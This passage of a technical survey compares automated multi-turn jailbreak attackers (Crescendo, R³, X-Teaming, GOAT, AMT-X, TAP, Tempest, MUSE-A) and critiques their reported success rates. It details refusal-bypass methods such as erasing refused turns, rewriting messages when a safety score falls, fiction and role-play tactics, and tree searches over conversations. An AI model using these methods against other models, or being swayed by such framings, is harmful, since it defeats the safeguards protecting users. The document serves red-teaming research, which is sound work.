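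Russinovich and colleagues tested the effect of backtracking by allowing 0, 5 or 10 backtracks on each of 15 tasks, with GPT-4 as the target. Without backtracking, one task still succeeded in every run, while another became difficult. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 partly made up for the lost backtracks. The researchers plotted the results task by task and gave no overall average, so the experiment shows that backtracking helps on some tasks but not how much it helps overall.

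*Reject, Remember, Retry* describes an attacker, R³, that erases refused turns and any other turn whose risk score fails to beat the best score so far, until it runs out of retries. R³ works from short notes rather than a transcript. A separate model keeps these notes, recording what the attacker has tried, why those attempts failed and which directions remain open.

Novikova and colleagues compared the full attacker with three variants. Each run could make at most 20 calls to the target.

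| Treatment of a failed turn | What the attacker remembers | ASR@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Erased from the target's history | Compact notes, including the reason for failure | 51.1% |
| Erased from the target's history | The remaining conversation, plus the evaluator's explanation of the failure | 48.3% |
| Erased from the target's history | The remaining conversation only | 36.1% |
| Left in the target's history | Compact notes | 35.6% |

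Erasing failed turns from the conversation did not help when the attacker also lost its record of them, probably because it kept writing similar messages. When it received an explanation of each failure, its success rate rose by about 12 percentage points, with the same budget and the same kind of history. Backtracking is therefore unlikely to work merely by giving the attacker more attempts, since the attacker without that record had just as many.

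Memory without erasure worked no better. In the last row, the attacker had full notes on its failures but the target could still see them, and success was more than 15 points lower than with the complete system. Crescendo provides both memory and erasure by keeping two histories, removing the refused question from the target's history but leaving it in the attacker's.

The pattern is more certain than the exact sizes of these effects. Each figure averages results from two quite different tests, the 15 original Crescendo tasks against Llama-3-8B and a set of HarmBench goals against GPT-4o. Judging from the percentages in the main results, there were about 90 HarmBench goals. One Crescendo task therefore moves the average by 3.3 points, and one HarmBench goal moves it by about half a point. The 2.8-point advantage of compact notes over plain explanations is smaller than the effect of one Crescendo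 task, while the larger gaps would require different outcomes on several tasks and goals.

R³ also erases far more than Crescendo would. It rejected about half of its attempts, including many where the target didn't refuse but the score didn't rise. The experiment is therefore better evidence for keeping separate histories than for the value of taking back refusals alone. The targets were old by 2026, and Novikova and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the most recent models.

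### Rewriting when the score falls

After each turn, X-Teaming compares the verifier's score with the previous turn's score instead of using a refusal judge. If the score has stayed the same or risen, the attacker moves on to the next step of the plan. If it has fallen, the prompt optimiser rewrites the message and the attacker tries again.

This rule misses some refusals. The first reply has no earlier score to compare with, so Rahman and colleagues compare it with zero, and even a flat refusal passes because it scores 1. If the second reply is also a refusal, the score is still 1 and the attacker moves on again. The rule works best after the conversation has made some progress, because a refusal then lowers the score.

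When a rewrite is necessary, X-Teaming uses TextGrad, a general method for improving a piece of text through written criticism. The name comes from an analogy with the way developers train neural networks. In ordinary gradient descent, a loss function $L$ measures how badly a model is doing with its current numerical settings $\theta$. The gradient $\nabla L(\theta)$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program takes a small step the other way:

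$$\theta' = \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A message consists of words, so nobody can subtract a gradient from it. TextGrad replaces the two parts of the calculation with calls to a language model:

$$g = \text{Criticise}(q, x, v, \rho, H), \qquad q' = \text{Edit}(q, g)$$

The attacker's message is $q$, the goal is $x$, the verifier's score is $v$, its written reason for that score is $\rho$, and the conversation so far is $H$. The criticism $g$ replaces the gradient and suggests how to change the message. The edited message is $q'$.

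Suppose the catering student asks the cooking assistant for quantities and the score falls from 3 to 2. The verifier's reason might be that the assistant gave only general proportions. The criticism could then be that the message asked too directly for the house recipe and didn't use the two ingredients the assistant had already mentioned. The edited message would start from those ingredients.

The analogy is limited because a small enough step down a true gradient is sure to reduce the loss, while written criticism may be wrong and the edit may make the message worse. X-Teaming therefore sends each edited message to the target and has the verifier score the reply. It stops rewriting when the score is at least as high as the previous turn's or when the retries run out.

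X-Teaming also discards failed turns, because only the best attempt at each step enters the history the attacker uses to write its next message. The paper describes this as prompt optimisation rather than backtracking.

### How much rewriting adds

Rahman and colleagues tested zero to four rewriting attempts per step, with ten plans and seven turns. They used the same specially trained Llama-3-8B and 41 goals as in their tests of plans and turns. The last two columns of the table below follow from the reported percentages and the number of goals.

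| Rewriting attempts allowed | ASR | Goals met, out of 41 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.7% | 29 | 56% to 82% |
| 1 | 92.7% | 38 | 81% to 97% |
| 2 | 97.6% | 40 | 87% to 100% |
| 3 | 90.2% | 37 | 77% to 96% |
| 4 | 90.2% | 37 | 77% to 96% |

The rise from no rewrite attempts to one is probably real. If rewriting made no difference, a gap of at least nine goals between two such samples would appear only about 2% of the time. The later changes are too small to support a trend. The results for one and two attempts differ by two goals, and a gap at least as large as the fall from 40 goals to 37 would appear by chance about 36% of the time.

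Rahman and colleagues explain the results for three and four attempts by noting that the optimiser stops as soon as the score recovers, so it often doesn't need the extra attempts. That could explain why success levelled off but not why it would fall. A fall could instead come from the turn limit, since each rewrite uses one of the seven turns, and an attacker that uses five on one step has only two left for the rest of the plan. Testing this would take many more than 41 goals.

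Rewrites count towards the turn limit, so the higher success rate didn't come from allowing the attacker more calls to the target. But the experiment doesn't show that TextGrad's criticism caused the gain, because an attacker with one rewrite can also discard a bad reply and keep a better one. To separate these effects, an experimenter could give another attacker the same number of retries but have it write a new message each time without any criticism.

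The true benefit of the first rewrite may also be smaller than 22 points, because the 70.7% baseline may be low by chance. It is the same seven-turn figure that was hard to reconcile with the eight-turn result in the test of conversation length. Zhang and colleagues swapped components between attackers under fixed budgets and found only moderate gains from rewriting and flow control.

The risk score that triggers the rewrite may also be a limited guide to how close an attack is to success. Novikova and colleagues tested this with R³ on HarmBench. Conversations whose score had risen above the lowest fifth of the scale were two to five times as likely to succeed later, but further increases improved the odds little. For deciding what to do next, the graded score therefore worked mostly as a refusal detector.

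A high score could leave the attacker stuck. Conversations that reached a score of 80 or more without success later succeeded 8.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% for those whose best score was between 40 and 60. R³ accepts a turn only if it beats the best score so far, so after a very high score it rejects almost every new turn until its retries run out. X-Teaming's rule is less prone to this because it accepts an equal score and compares each turn only with the previous one.

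## Choosing and switching tactics during the conversation

X-Teaming's attacker can reword a message or add steps to its plan, but it can't change the persona it started with. GOAT has no plan. Its attacker model picks a tactic at every turn, so if one fails, it can try another in the same conversation. AMT-X, a system from July 2026, also picks a tactic at every turn, but it chooses mostly by explicit rules.

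### GOAT's loop

At each turn, GOAT's attacker model writes an observation about the target's last reply, a thought about progress towards the goal, a strategy and a message, in that order. The program sends only the message to the target. It stores the other three parts in the attacker's history, where the model can read its earlier reasoning at later turns.

The order matters because a language model produces each word based on the words before it, so its description of what went wrong and what to try next influences the message it then writes. Pavlova and colleagues adapted this from chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer.

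Suppose the cooking assistant has declined to list the ingredients of the house sauce but offered to talk about its flavour. GOAT's next turn might look like this:

| Part | Content | Seen by the target |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The assistant won't list ingredients but is willing to discuss flavour | No |
| Thought | A detailed description of the flavour would give away some ingredients | No |
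| Strategy | Put the question inside a piece of fiction | No |
| Message | A request for a short scene in which a diner describes the sauce | Yes |

Two of GOAT's seven tactics are meant to control the form of the target's reply, such as its opening words. Three mix the forbidden request with acceptable ones so that the whole message looks more compliant. The other two use fiction, either inventing a setting for the request or giving the target a role to play.

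The attacker's standing instructions contain a name, a definition and some example conversations for each tactic. A tester can therefore add a tactic by describing it in plain language, without retraining the attacker. The attacker may use one tactic for several turns, switch to another or combine several in a single message.

### Reasoning forward from a refusal

GOAT's published algorithm only adds to the two histories. It has no step for detecting a refusal or for deleting or retrying a turn, so the attacker reasons about a refusal as it would any other reply, whereas Crescendo would erase it.

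Leaving refusals in the conversation may lower GOAT's success rate. In the tests of R³ described earlier, keeping failed turns in the target's context lowered the success rate by more than 15 points. But some of GOAT's tactics refer to the wording of a refusal and would make no sense if the program had erased it. Pavlova and colleagues don't test a version of GOAT that erases refusals, so the net effect is unknown. Leaving refusals in place does let GOAT run in an ordinary chat window, because it never needs to edit the conversation.

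GOAT's judge runs only at the end of the conversation, so until then the attacker has to assess its own progress. If it mistakes a useful partial answer for a failure, it may abandon a tactic that was working. The algorithm also continues to the turn limit after a success, because nothing has detected the success yet. However, GOAT needs fewer models than Crescendo, and according to Pavlova and colleagues it makes a third as many language model calls per turn.

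### How GOAT performed

Pavlova and colleagues tested GOAT on the 100 goals in JailbreakBench, with at most five turns per conversation and ten conversations per goal. They chose five turns because Llama 2 7B, the target with the smallest context window, could process only 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

The attacker was a "helpful-only" model, trained to assist with any request, including borderline harmful ones. It had no special training in red-teaming. An ordinary safety-trained model might refuse to write the attacks, and Pavlova and colleagues note that GOAT's success depends heavily on the attacker model.

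In this test, GOAT achieved its headline ASR@10 figures of 97% against Llama 3.1 8B and 88% against GPT-4-Turbo. Its lowest was 85%, against Llama 2 7B. In a revised version published at a machine-learning conference in 2025, Pavlova and colleagues reported 96% against Llama 3.1 8B, 91% against Llama 3.1 70B and 94% against GPT-4o. Newer models have superseded all of these targets.

An attacker can reach these ten-attempt rates even if most of its individual conversations fail. If all goals were equally hard, a success rate of about 30% per conversation would be enough to reach 97% over ten, and 19% would be enough to reach 88%.

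A later rerun produced much lower figures. *FERRET* (2026), which introduces a rival method for targets that accept images, gave GOAT extra image-based tactics and limited it to three turns. GOAT succeeded in 18.1% of conversations against Llama Maverick, 15.2% against GPT-4o and 13.8% against Claude Haiku. Much of the gap from the original figures could come from counting each conversation separately, because ten attempts per goal, each with a 15.2% chance of success, could meet up to 81% of goals. The shorter conversations and different tactics may account for some of the rest.

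### The comparison with Crescendo

To compare GOAT with Crescendo fairly, Pavlova and colleagues rebuilt Crescendo with the same helpful-only attacker. They kept its original prompts and retry logic and limited both methods to five requests to the target. GOAT had the higher success rate on all five targets, whether measured over one conversation or ten.

Holding the attacker model fixed removes one common confound. The five-request limit still favours GOAT, because Crescendo escalates gradually and normally has ten rounds. Pavlova and colleagues themselves found that Crescendo needed more turns to reach its best performance. The result is good evidence that GOAT works faster, but weaker evidence that it would win if both methods had more requests.

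The experiment also can't show that choosing among tactics caused GOAT's advantage over Crescendo, because it changed the tactics, the written reasoning and the treatment of refusals together. Pavlova and colleagues don't report results for a version that picks one of the seven tactics at random each turn, which would test the value of the choice, or for a version restricted to one tactic, which would test the value of having several.

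In successful conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, GOAT overwhelmingly began with the two fiction-based tactics and used a more even mix by the final turn. This confirms that the attacker switches tactics, but the paper's count leaves out failed conversations. If those followed the same pattern, the switching may have had little to do with success.

### AMT-X's explicit rules

*AMT-X* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) argues that attackers such as GOAT improvise, which makes it hard to repeat an attack or tell which part of it succeeded. Its own system works in five phases. The attacker learns what the target claims it can do, finds out what the target refuses, points out any tension between the two, presents the request as part of a legitimate task, and asks for the complete answer.

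A refusal is useful in the second phase because it shows the limits of what the target will discuss. The cooking assistant might first say that it can explain any sauce, then refuse to discuss the house recipe. In the third phase, the attacker would press it on why one is acceptable and the other isn't.

After each reply, an analyser gives separate scores between 0 and 1 for refusal, cooperation and disclosure (how much of the sought information the reply contains). It also estimates progress in each phase. The analyser is the attacker model with a different instruction, set to always give the same scores to the same reply.

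The separate scores can distinguish replies that a single scale would not. The cooking assistant scores high on both refusal and cooperation if it refuses to share the recipe but warmly offers to help the customer invent a similar sauce, while a curt refusal scores high only on refusal.

AMT-X then narrows down a library of 31 tactics:

1. It keeps the tactics for the current phase and removes those that it has already used or blacklisted in this conversation. If none remain, it looks in neighbouring phases.
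2. It prefers tactics suited to the type of goal.
3. It adjusts to the last reply. After a strong refusal it keeps the less direct tactics. If the target has started to disclose something, it favours tactics from the last two phases. If the target is merely cooperative, it keeps the more direct ones.
4. It prefers tactics on a hand-made list of those known to work well for this type of goal.
5. A statistical rule, UCB1, picks one of the tactics that are left.

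The third step checks the refusal score first and considers the cooperation score only if refusal is low, so a warm refusal and a curt one both lead to the less direct tactics. The difference in tone can still affect the wording of the message, since the attacker model reads the whole conversation before writing it.

From the third phase on, if a turn gets almost nothing from the target and also fails its phase's objective, AMT-X removes the turn from the target's history, gives the attacker the turn back and blacklists the tactic. It changes tactics as GOAT does and erases failed turns much as Crescendo erases refused ones, so like Crescendo it needs control over the history. The blacklist has little effect because the first step already drops every tactic the attacker has used.

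### The UCB1 rule

The last step treats the choice of tactic as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, with unknown and different average payouts. The gambler has to divide coins between playing a promising machine and finding out whether another is better.

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced UCB1 as a simple way to balance the two. After trying every option once, it picks the option $j$ with the largest value of

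$$\bar{x}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln n}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the average reward from option $j$ so far, with every reward between 0 and 1. $n_j$ is the number of times the program has tried option $j$, and $n$ is the total number of tries across all options. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large for an option with few tries and shrinks as the program tries it more often. The sum is called an "upper confidence bound" (UCB) because it is an optimistic estimate of the option's true average.

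In AMT-X the options are tactics and the average reward is a tactic's success rate against one type of goal. Suppose three tactics remain for the next message to the cooking assistant, and earlier conversations have provided 20 tries:

| Tactic | Tries | Successes | Success rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 9 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 1.46 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 0.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

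For tactic A, the bonus is $\sqrt{2 \ln 20 / 12} = \sqrt{5.99/12} \approx 0.71$. UCB1 picks C, although it has failed both times, because two tries are little evidence of how good it is. If C fails again, the new totals are 1.46 for A, 1.51 for B and 1.42 for C, so UCB1 picks B next. If B fails too, it picks A. Exploration has then used two turns, which matters little over hundreds of choices but a lot in a conversation limited to 12 or 15 turns.

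### Whether UCB1 suits a conversation

Auer and colleagues proved that UCB1 wastes few choices in the long run. Take an option whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best one's. The expected number of times that UCB1 picks it in $n$ choices is at most

$$\frac{8 \ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}$$

The bound on how often UCB1 is expected to pick an inferior tactic grows only with the logarithm of $n$, the number of choices, but it is large even when $n$ is small. If the inferior tactic succeeds 20 percentage points less often than the best one, the bound for 125 choices is about 970, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of choices. It falls below that number only after about 1,500 choices. UCB1 can do much better than this worst case, but Auer and colleagues ran their experiments for 100,000 choices, far more than 125.

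AMT-X has far less data to learn from. Every phase has more tactics than turns, so it will rarely use the same tactic twice in a conversation. The success rates in the formula must therefore come from other conversations, as they do in agents that keep a library of tactics between runs. In the run that Shen and colleagues describe in most detail, 42 attacks took about 125 turns. With 31 tactics and seven types of goal, there are 217 pairings, so most would have had no record or a single try. UCB1 always tries options with no record first, and it picks at random if none of them has a record.

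The proof also assumes that an option's average reward stays the same. In a conversation, a tactic that fails at the second turn might succeed at the sixth because of what the target has written in between. Auer and colleagues name changing rewards as an extension of their work. AMT-X reduces the problem by using phases to compare only tactics meant for similar moments, but it doesn't remove it.

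Other systems that choose attacks with bandits also need plenty of data. *Red-Bandit* (2025), which chooses between attack styles, outperformed a rival method when its query budget allowed enough exploration. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) chooses among over 8 trillion combinations of a query and two tactics. It examines 500 random candidates at each trial and uses similarities in meaning to extend what it has learned to untried combinations. AMT-X can't generalize this way because it uses UCB1, which treats every tactic as unrelated to the others. Adaptive Instruction Composition also excludes combinations that have succeeded, so that it has to apply what it has learned to new ones, whereas AMT-X blacklists failures.

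### AMT-X's results

Shen and colleagues tested AMT-X against six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, with one goal from each of seven categories. That made 42 attacks per run, and they repeated the run three times.

A jury of three small models from different developers debated each reply and voted on a checklist. The lenient success rate counts an attack if the final reply passes at least one of three critical items. The strict rate requires all three, which together demand a complete answer with real and usable detail. Across runs, AMT-X's lenient rate ranged from 97.6% to 100%, while its strict rates were 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%.

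Even the strict figures may be too high. In a small trial on 34 human-labelled replies, the jury wrongly flagged about 36% of the acceptable ones. The same jury also scores turns during the attack, so AMT-X can learn to exploit the jury's quirks instead of achieving the goal. Shen and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound for an attacker who sees only the target's replies. They didn't rerun any earlier attacker on these targets and don't claim that AMT-X is more successful than GOAT or Crescendo.

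Their one ablation stopped the attacker at successively later phases. The table gives successes out of 42:

| Last phase allowed | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out what the target refuses | 12 (28.6%) | 10 (23.8%) |
| Pointing out tensions | 15 (35.7%) | 11 (26.2%) |
| Presenting a legitimate task | 41 (97.6%) | 30 (71.4%) |
| All phases, average of three runs | 41.3 (98.4%) | 30 (71.4%) |

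The jump at the fourth phase is far too large to be chance, but capping the phases removes turns as well as tactics. Under the normal limits, an attacker that stops after the third phase has seven turns, and one that stops after the fourth has nine. Two extra turns seem unlikely to explain so large a rise by themselves, so the new tactics probably matter. The experiment can't show whether those tactics would work just as well at the start of a conversation.

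The final phase made no measurable difference. Shen and colleagues compared the capped attacker's 30 strict successes with the 33 in their best full run and suggested that the final phase produces more usable answers. But the other two full runs had 28 and 29, so the three full runs averaged 30, the same as the capped attacker.

The typical successful attack didn't follow the five phases in order either. Going through them one at a time would take four turns before the final phase began. In the best run, at least half of the 41 successes took no more than two turns, yet AMT-X recorded 30 of them in the final phase. Many conversations must therefore have used a shortcut that jumps to the final phase as soon as the target starts to disclose something. For these targets, reacting quickly to a promising reply seems to have mattered more often than completing the sequence.

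The ablation doesn't test the choice of tactic. Shen and colleagues didn't replace UCB1 with a random pick, switch off the filters or merge the analyser's scores, so the high success rates can't be credited to UCB1, the filters or the separate scores.

### Free reasoning or explicit rules

GOAT is more flexible than AMT-X. Its attacker can respond to any detail in a reply, including one that nobody thought to score, and can combine tactics freely. AMT-X picks one tactic per turn, and its designers have to give each new tactic a phase, a directness rating and a list of suitable goals. AMT-X's analyser also reads only the first 1,500 characters of a reply, so it can miss a disclosure near the end of a long answer.

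Explicit rules make the decisions easier to inspect. A tester can look up why AMT-X chose a tactic and switch off one rule to see what changes. Records of which tactics work can also point to weaknesses in a particular target, and *Red-Bandit* proposes using its own choices this way. GOAT's written reasoning is easier to read than a table of scores, but the model could sample a different strategy for the same conversation next time.

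Conversations still vary between runs even though the rules are repeatable, because AMT-X's attacker samples the wording of its messages and the targets sample their replies. Three runs with identical settings differed by 12 points on the strict success rate. Shen and colleagues have made the decisions reproducible for a given reply, which helps with diagnosis, but a second run will soon receive different replies.

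Rules that learn from success also need an accurate measure of it. The planner in *RedTWIZ* (Horal, Pina and colleagues, 2025) schedules whole attack strategies, and false successes would mislead it. *RedTWIZ* therefore uses a judge that missed a quarter of the harmful code but was right 88% of the time when it flagged code as harmful. The rejected alternative missed almost nothing, but only 63% of the code it flagged was harmful. AMT-X's jury is too lenient, so it could likewise make weak tactics look effective.

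The attacker's message may not carry out the chosen strategy, though both approaches assume that it does. Pavlova and colleagues report that weaker attacker models sometimes reply to the strategy as if it were part of the conversation. A subtler mismatch would be harder to notice. For example, the attacker could say it will use a fictional setting for the sauce and then write a plain question about its ingredients. A tester who counts tactics by the stated strategy would record that turn as a failure of fiction, although the target never saw any.

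AMT-X chooses the tactic in advance but still has this problem. Its attacker receives the tactic as inspiration, not as a script. Before sending a message, the attacker must predict the target's reply, much as ActorAttack does in self-talk, and switch to a more indirect framing if it expects a refusal. The final message may retain little of the tactic that UCB1 selected, but the result still counts towards that tactic's record.

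Shen and colleagues' list of decisive tactics is also weak because it counts only the tactic used in the first turn to reach the success threshold and leaves out any earlier turn that made the success possible. A separate model could label the tactic in each message without seeing the attacker's stated strategy, which would show how often the label and the stated strategy match. Neither Pavlova and colleagues nor Shen and colleagues report such a check, so their counts are more reliable as a record of which tactics the attackers chose than of which tactics worked.

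## Searching across several conversations

When a conversation is beyond repair, the attacker can abandon it and start another. ActorAttack restarts with another name it has linked to the goal, and X-Teaming restarts with another of its plans. In the cooking assistant example, ActorAttack might drop the bottling company and ask about the chef, while X-Teaming might replace the catering student with a food writer.

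A restart discards a persona that makes the target more likely to refuse, but it can require many calls to the target. X-Teaming's default of ten plans with seven turns each allows 70 calls per goal, and the 50 plans of ten turns that it used against Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed 500. By default, X-Teaming picks its plans at random, so one plan's failure doesn't affect which plan comes next.

In their 2026 survey, Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of repetition from branching. They count an attack as branching only if the attacker uses information from several conversations to decide what to explore, keep or try later. Tree search does this by comparing several attempts and continuing from some of them.

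### TAP's tree of prompts

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning). TAP extends PAIR, which improves one prompt at a time in a chain, by writing several new versions of each prompt. Each node in TAP's tree is a single prompt, stored with the attacker's record of the earlier prompts, replies and scores on that branch. The target receives only the prompt, so TAP does not yet search over dialogues.

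Each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes $b$ new versions of every prompt in the current layer.
2. An evaluator model removes the versions that no longer ask for the same information as the goal. The target never receives these.
3. TAP sends the remaining prompts to the target, and the evaluator scores each reply from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. TAP keeps the $w$ prompts with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

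*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) describes this as beam search, a search that keeps only a limited number of candidates at each layer. If one new version of the prompt asks the cooking assistant for a soup recipe, the evaluator removes it as off-topic. If a second version gets a refusal and a third gets a vague description of the sauce, the description scores higher and the third version is more likely to be kept.

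Mehrotra and colleagues tested TAP on 50 AdvBench goals, with four versions per prompt, a width of ten and a depth of ten rounds.

| Target | TAP: ASR | TAP: mean calls to target | PAIR: ASR | PAIR: mean calls to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 28.8 | 60% | 39.6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 84% | 22.5 | 44% | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 16.2 | 78% | 40.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60% | 116.2 | 24% | 55.0 |
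| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 66.4 | 0% | 60.0 |

Branching made a large difference. With only one new version per prompt, TAP succeeded on 48% of goals against GPT-4-Turbo, even though Mehrotra and colleagues repeated that search 40 times per goal to make up for its smaller size. With branching but without the off-topic filter, TAP succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 calls on average. The filter clearly reduced the number of calls, but the 12-point difference in success is six goals and could be chance.

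Ranking the prompts by score seems to have added little. In another test, the evaluator gave only a yes or a no, and TAP still succeeded on 86% of goals with 23.4 calls. A yes ends the search, so every surviving prompt had the same score and TAP had to choose among them arbitrarily. Ranking probably added little partly because TAP doesn't discard any prompts by score until the end of the second round, after up to 20 calls, and many searches had probably succeeded by then.

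TAP had much lower success rates in a later test. In *Tree-Based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks*, Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues (2025) limited the number of queries and used 200 HarmBench goals. TAP succeeded on 20% of them against GPT-4o and 4% against Claude 4 Sonnet.

### How many calls a tree can make

TAP starts from one prompt, so the first round makes at most $b$ calls. If nothing is pruned, the next round starts from $b$ prompts and makes $b^2$ calls, and the number keeps multiplying until the width limit stops it. After $i$ rounds there are at most $\min(b^i, w)$ prompts left, each of which produces $b$ more. Over $d$ rounds, the number of calls $N$ is therefore at most

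$$N \le b \sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \min(b^i, w) \le b\,w\,d$$

With TAP's settings, the sum is $4 + 16 + 8 \times 40 = 340$. Mehrotra and colleagues' formula includes one more round, which gives 380, and they also give a simpler bound of 400. Without the width limit, ten rounds could take nearly 1.4 million calls.

The averages in the table are far lower because most searches succeed early and the filter removes candidates before they reach the target. They may also leave out some calls made in failed searches. Without the off-topic filter, a failed search should use all 340 calls, so the 14 goals that failed in that test would alone bring the average to about 95. The reported average was 55.4, so either it excludes failed searches or some of them ended early, perhaps because the attacker model produced unusable output.

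The same bound holds for a tree of conversations if $d$ is the turn limit. Li and colleagues give a more general version, in which the total is at most the number of conversations active at each turn, summed over all turns. Each call also resends the conversation so far, so ten calls late in a dialogue process more text than ten single prompts.

An attacker needs control over the history to continue one conversation in several ways, just as it does to backtrack. Without that control, it would have to replay the conversation from the start for each branch, and the target might reply differently.

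### Tempest's tree of conversations

*Tempest* (Zhou and Arel, 2025) moved the search from prompts to conversations. An AI system called Zochi devised the method, ran the experiments and wrote the paper, and human experts checked the code and results.

A node in Tempest is a whole conversation up to the current turn. At each turn, the attacker writes $B$ different next messages for every active conversation and sends them all to the target. A judge scores each reply $m_t$ from 0 (a refusal or a safe answer) to 10 (full compliance). Tempest adds up the scores,

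$$\Gamma = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma(m_t)$$

where $\gamma(m_t)$ is the score at turn $t$ and $T$ is the number of turns so far. It keeps the $K$ conversations with the highest totals and drops those in which the target has conceded little or nothing. Unlike TAP's off-topic filter, this pruning can only save calls at later turns, because the score depends on a reply that the target has already given.

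Ranking conversations by their running total favors steady concessions. A conversation with scores of 3, 3 and 3 ranks above one with 0, 1 and 6, although the second one's last reply is closer to the goal.

Tempest also collects partial disclosures and the tactics that led to them from each branch, then uses these when it writes messages for the other branches. Suppose the cooking assistant reveals in one branch that the sauce contains anchovies, while another branch is about cooking times. The attacker can then ask in the second branch how long the anchovies should cook, although the assistant hasn't mentioned them there.

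Zhou and Arel tested Tempest on JailbreakBench's 100 goals with a limit of five turns. They compared it with Crescendo and GOAT, each run once and ten times.

| Target | Tempest, one search | Tempest, calls per success | GOAT, one run (6 calls) | GOAT, ten runs (60 calls) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100% | 44.0 | 55.7% | 91.6% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 48.2 | 46.6% | 87.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | 51.8 | 55.0% | 91.0% |

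One Tempest search uses as many queries as seven to nine GOAT runs, so the ten-run column is the fairer comparison. Tempest leads by one to nine points there. Zhou and Arel also claim that Tempest needs fewer queries, but they compare its average number of queries per success with GOAT's full allowance of 60. GOAT met about half the goals in its first six queries, so it would average far fewer than 60 if it stopped as soon as it succeeded.

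Tempest's success rate against GPT-4 rose from 41% with one branch to 97% with five. If all goals were equally hard, five independent runs with a 41% chance each would succeed at least once 93% of the time, so extra attempts could account for most of the rise. The experiment varied only the number of branches, so it doesn't show how much sharing between branches contributed.

Tempest also doesn't make clear what counts as a success in its rates. In one place Zhou and Arel require a reply that scores 10, and in another they also accept a high enough running total. Under the looser definition, a conversation could count as a success even if no single reply meets the goal.

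### MUSE-A and Monte Carlo tree search

Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MUSE*, present an attack called MUSE-A that takes its options from frame semantics. This is a theory in linguistics which holds that understanding a word calls up a network of related concepts, its frame. MUSE-A uses the idea to generate three kinds of move:

- Expansion brings in people, events or things connected with the goal, such as the farm that grows the restaurant's tomatoes.
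- Decomposition splits the goal into smaller questions, such as which herbs suit a sauce like this and how to thicken it.
- Redirection gives the question a setting in which it seems reasonable, such as a kitchen inspection.

A node is again a dialogue, and each link between nodes is one of these moves. MUSE-A searches the tree with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how promising each branch is by simulating many conversations to the end. Each simulation starts at the root and follows existing branches to the edge of the tree. It adds a new node there, continues the conversation with randomly chosen moves until the attack succeeds or runs out of turns, and records the result at every node along the path.

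To choose among existing branches, MUSE-A uses a version of the UCB1 rule at each node:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(c, a) = \frac{Q(c,a)}{N(c,a)} + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(c)}{N(c,a)}}$$

Here $c$ is the dialogue so far and $a$ is a possible move. $Q(c,a)$ is the total reward from simulations that made this move, $N(c,a)$ is the number of those simulations, and $N(c)$ is the number that reached the dialogue. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight on exploration. MUSE-A doesn't delete weak branches, though it may rarely return to them.

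After each turn, MUSE-A also puts the original goal to the target directly, using the conversation as context but leaving this test question out of the history. GPT-4o scores the answer for safety, and the reward is 1 if it is unsafe enough and 0 otherwise. Each turn therefore takes up to two calls to the target, so $n$ simulations with the usual five turns make at most $10n$ calls.

The yes-or-no reward gives the search little guidance. Until the first success, $Q$ is zero everywhere, so the formula picks the move with the fewest tries. The learned averages can help only after a success, when the goal already counts towards the success rate. They are more useful for Yan and colleagues' other purpose, finding risky turns for safety training. *LLaVAShield* (2025), which applies a similar search to dialogues with images, uses a graded reward, so a partial answer can raise a branch's value before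 any attempt has succeeded.

On HarmBench, MUSE-A did better than Yan and colleagues' runs of ActorAttack:

| Target | MUSE-A | MUSE-A, model calls per success | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 36.0% | 12.1 | 14.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.5% | 5.2 | 13.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.5% | 6.0 | 57.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 7.5 | 19.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.0% | 26.1 | 1.0% |

The call counts cover successful attacks only. Against GPT-4o, 76% of goals failed, and the table doesn't include what those searches cost.

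Removing any one kind of move lowered the success rate against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench by five to seven points, averaged over five runs. All three kinds seem to help. Every run used the tree search, so this experiment doesn't measure its contribution.

The comparison with ActorAttack is weak. ActorAttack's developers reported 84.5% against GPT-4o, far above the 19.5% in the table. When *Not All Turns Matter* reran both attacks with HarmBench's classifier as the judge, ActorAttack averaged 36.6% and MUSE-A 21.7%. Which attack does better depends partly on the target. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the one target that both studies used, MUSE-A was still ahead on HarmBench, by 51.6% to 34.6%, but it fell far behind against the newer gpt-oss-20b.

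Guo and colleagues search a dialogue tree only while training their attacker, DialTree. At test time, DialTree holds one conversation of up to five turns, so the target receives only a few calls. The attacker succeeded on an average of 81.5% of goals across 12 targets.

### What repeated runs can show

A tree search and a series of restarts both give the attacker more chances, and the value of those chances depends on how the difficulty is spread over the goals. In the earlier example, where every goal falls with probability 0.2 per run, ten independent runs meet 89% of them. But suppose that half the goals fall with probability 0.4 and the other half never fall. The average for one run is still 20%, but ten runs now meet only

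$$0.5 \times (1 - 0.6^{10}) \approx 49.7\%$$
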